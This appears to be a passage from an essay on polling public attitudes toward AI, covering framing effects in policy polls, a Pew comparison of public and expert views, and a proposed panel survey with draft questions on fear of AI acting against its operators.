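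These changes over time don't show how the briefings affected opinion. The researchers did not report what people thought before reading them and had no uninformed comparison group. Respondents came from opt-in panels and read the material alone, so they couldn't question an expert or hear how a rule would affect someone else. Most also found arguments on both sides convincing, which could reflect open-mindedness or agreement bias.

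Exercises that include discussion have their own problems. Dreksler and colleagues describe a project with OpenAI in which a thousand Americans ranked and submitted concerns about AI, but only six joined the roundtable that followed. In another project, about a thousand Americans helped write principles for an Anthropic model. The model trained on them showed less bias than one trained on the company's own principles. This project put the public's answers to direct use, but a few exercises chosen and run with AI companies are no substitute for giving the public a say in the law.

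### Choosing between policies

Support for a policy depends heavily on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% did. A campaigner could honestly report the first result as majority support for a ban, but most voters preferred the milder safety standards when they had that option.

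A forced choice can also hide support for both options. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll that let voters assign responsibility for AI to several groups, and 54% assigned a great deal to the technology industry and 51% to the federal government.

These questions, and experiments like Lundgren and Tallberg's that vary several features of a proposal at once, are useful for choosing between broad approaches but much less useful for technical details. The 86% who want an off switch have not said whether it should work through the specialised chips, access to the model, or the power supply to a data centre, and engineers would have to test which of these works.

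Pollsters could still ask whether people think a particular rule would be fair and effective. Dreksler and colleagues cite an analysis of 89 datasets on climate policy in which those two beliefs were the most important predictors of support. If a government knows that people doubt a rule will work, it can improve the rule or explain it better. But the ceiling problem remains unless the question also mentions a drawback of the rule.

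### Estimating how dangerous AI is

Surveys of the public are a poor way to estimate the chance that people will lose control of AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and found that their outlooks were very different.

| Pew surveys, 2024 | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
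| AI will have a positive impact on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

The experts were US-based authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Pew had no official figures on AI experts to use for weighting the answers, so the results describe only those who replied. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women were positive about AI's impact on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. An equal number of men and women would have lowered it to about 50%, still nearly three times the public's figure.

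One view is that the public's fear is no evidence of risk. Most people have no special knowledge of how AI systems behave, and their estimates of the risk of extinction can change enormously with the format of the question, so no engineer would use them to set a safety margin. People may have useful evidence about harms they have experienced, such as scams or unfair rejections by hiring software, but nobody has everyday experience of a highly capable system escaping control.

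That argument also applies to lay confidence, so a fall in public fear would be no reason to relax safety rules. The experts in Pew's survey don't settle the matter either, because a person can present excellent work on image recognition without having studied how to control advanced AI. Experts who do estimate the risk of extinction disagree widely. McClain and colleagues also found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in how firms develop AI, compared with 39% of experts at companies.

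The other view is that people are entitled to decide which risks to accept, whatever experts think the odds are. An expert can estimate the chance of a disaster, but that doesn't determine whether the benefits justify the risk or who should bear it. This argument has some force because 76% of the experts in the table expected to benefit personally, compared with 24% of the public. People who expect to gain from a technology may reasonably accept a risk that others reject.

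Lay people may also care about features of a risk that an average death toll leaves out. In a study published in 1979, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked groups of people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while risk experts ranked it 20th. The League members expected few deaths from it in an ordinary year, but they were thinking of how bad a disastrous year could be.

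People have a right to refuse a risk, but they may reject a system because they believe something false about it, and correcting the mistake could change their decision. A national poll also leaves out people in other countries and future generations, who would share the consequences of losing control of AI. Legislators can still consider their interests.

Governments should therefore take the probability of losing control from technical evidence and ask the public what risk it would accept. A suitable question would give people a range of expert estimates and specific benefits, then ask whether to go ahead. Researchers would also need to randomly vary how they present the odds. Polls have rarely included such a question.

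### A survey of control fear that policymakers could use

A useful survey could follow the German example and interview 1,000 people a month, drawn from a probability panel because opt-in samples are less accurate and more exposed to bots. With weighting like Annenberg's, the change from one three-month period to the next would have a margin of error of about 3.3 points. If interviews were spread evenly over each month, there would always be a recent reading from before a major incident, which pollsters lacked in July 2026. Comparing the month before an incident with the month after would reveal changes of about 6 points or more.

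Each person should take part three times, six months apart, because two interviews can't separate real changes of mind from careless answers. With three, researchers can estimate a question's reliability, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's underlying opinions:

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second answers, and so on. If all three correlations were 0.64, the reliability would be 0.64, and all the apparent switching would be noise. If the correlation between the first and third answers were only 0.50 and the other two were still 0.64, the reliability would be 0.82, and many people would really have changed their minds. The formula assumes that the question is equally reliable each time.

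The questions should keep the different fears apart.

| Draft question | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| What, if anything, worries you about AI? (asked first, in people's own words) | Naming a danger can prompt people to report fear of it |
| How likely is it that, within ten years, an AI system will kill many people by acting against the wishes of those running it? | Extinction questions mix control fear with misuse worry and often set no date |
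| How likely is it that, within ten years, someone will use AI to kill many people? | A forced choice hides people who fear both |
| How much do you worry about each of these? | "Concerned" can mean likely, terrible or frightening |
| How much say do people like you have over AI? And over nuclear power? | Feeling powerless may have little to do with AI |
| Should the law require outside safety tests for the most powerful AI, if this delays new medical tools by a year? | Nearly everyone supports rules that seem to cost nothing |
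| Would you like to send your view on this to your representative in Congress? | Fear often has low salience when people vote |

Every scale should have a label on each point and a "don't know" option. A random half of respondents should get reversed versions of any agree-or-disagree statements, so that researchers can measure agreement bias. The question about safety tests should have randomly assigned versions that mention no drawback, a higher price or a longer delay. Another random group should read a balanced briefing before answering, which would show whether information changes opinions, something the Maryland survey could not do.

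The survey should end by asking what kind of AI people had in mind, because that will change over the years.

A public research council could pay for the survey, and a committee that includes both supporters and opponents of stricter rules could choose the questions. The organisers should publish the full questionnaire in the order it was asked, along with anonymous data, which only 17% of the publications in the Centre for the Governance of AI's database provided. Until then, the cheapest start would be to add the two questions on likelihood to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel, which kept 93% of its members between its two 2026 surveys.
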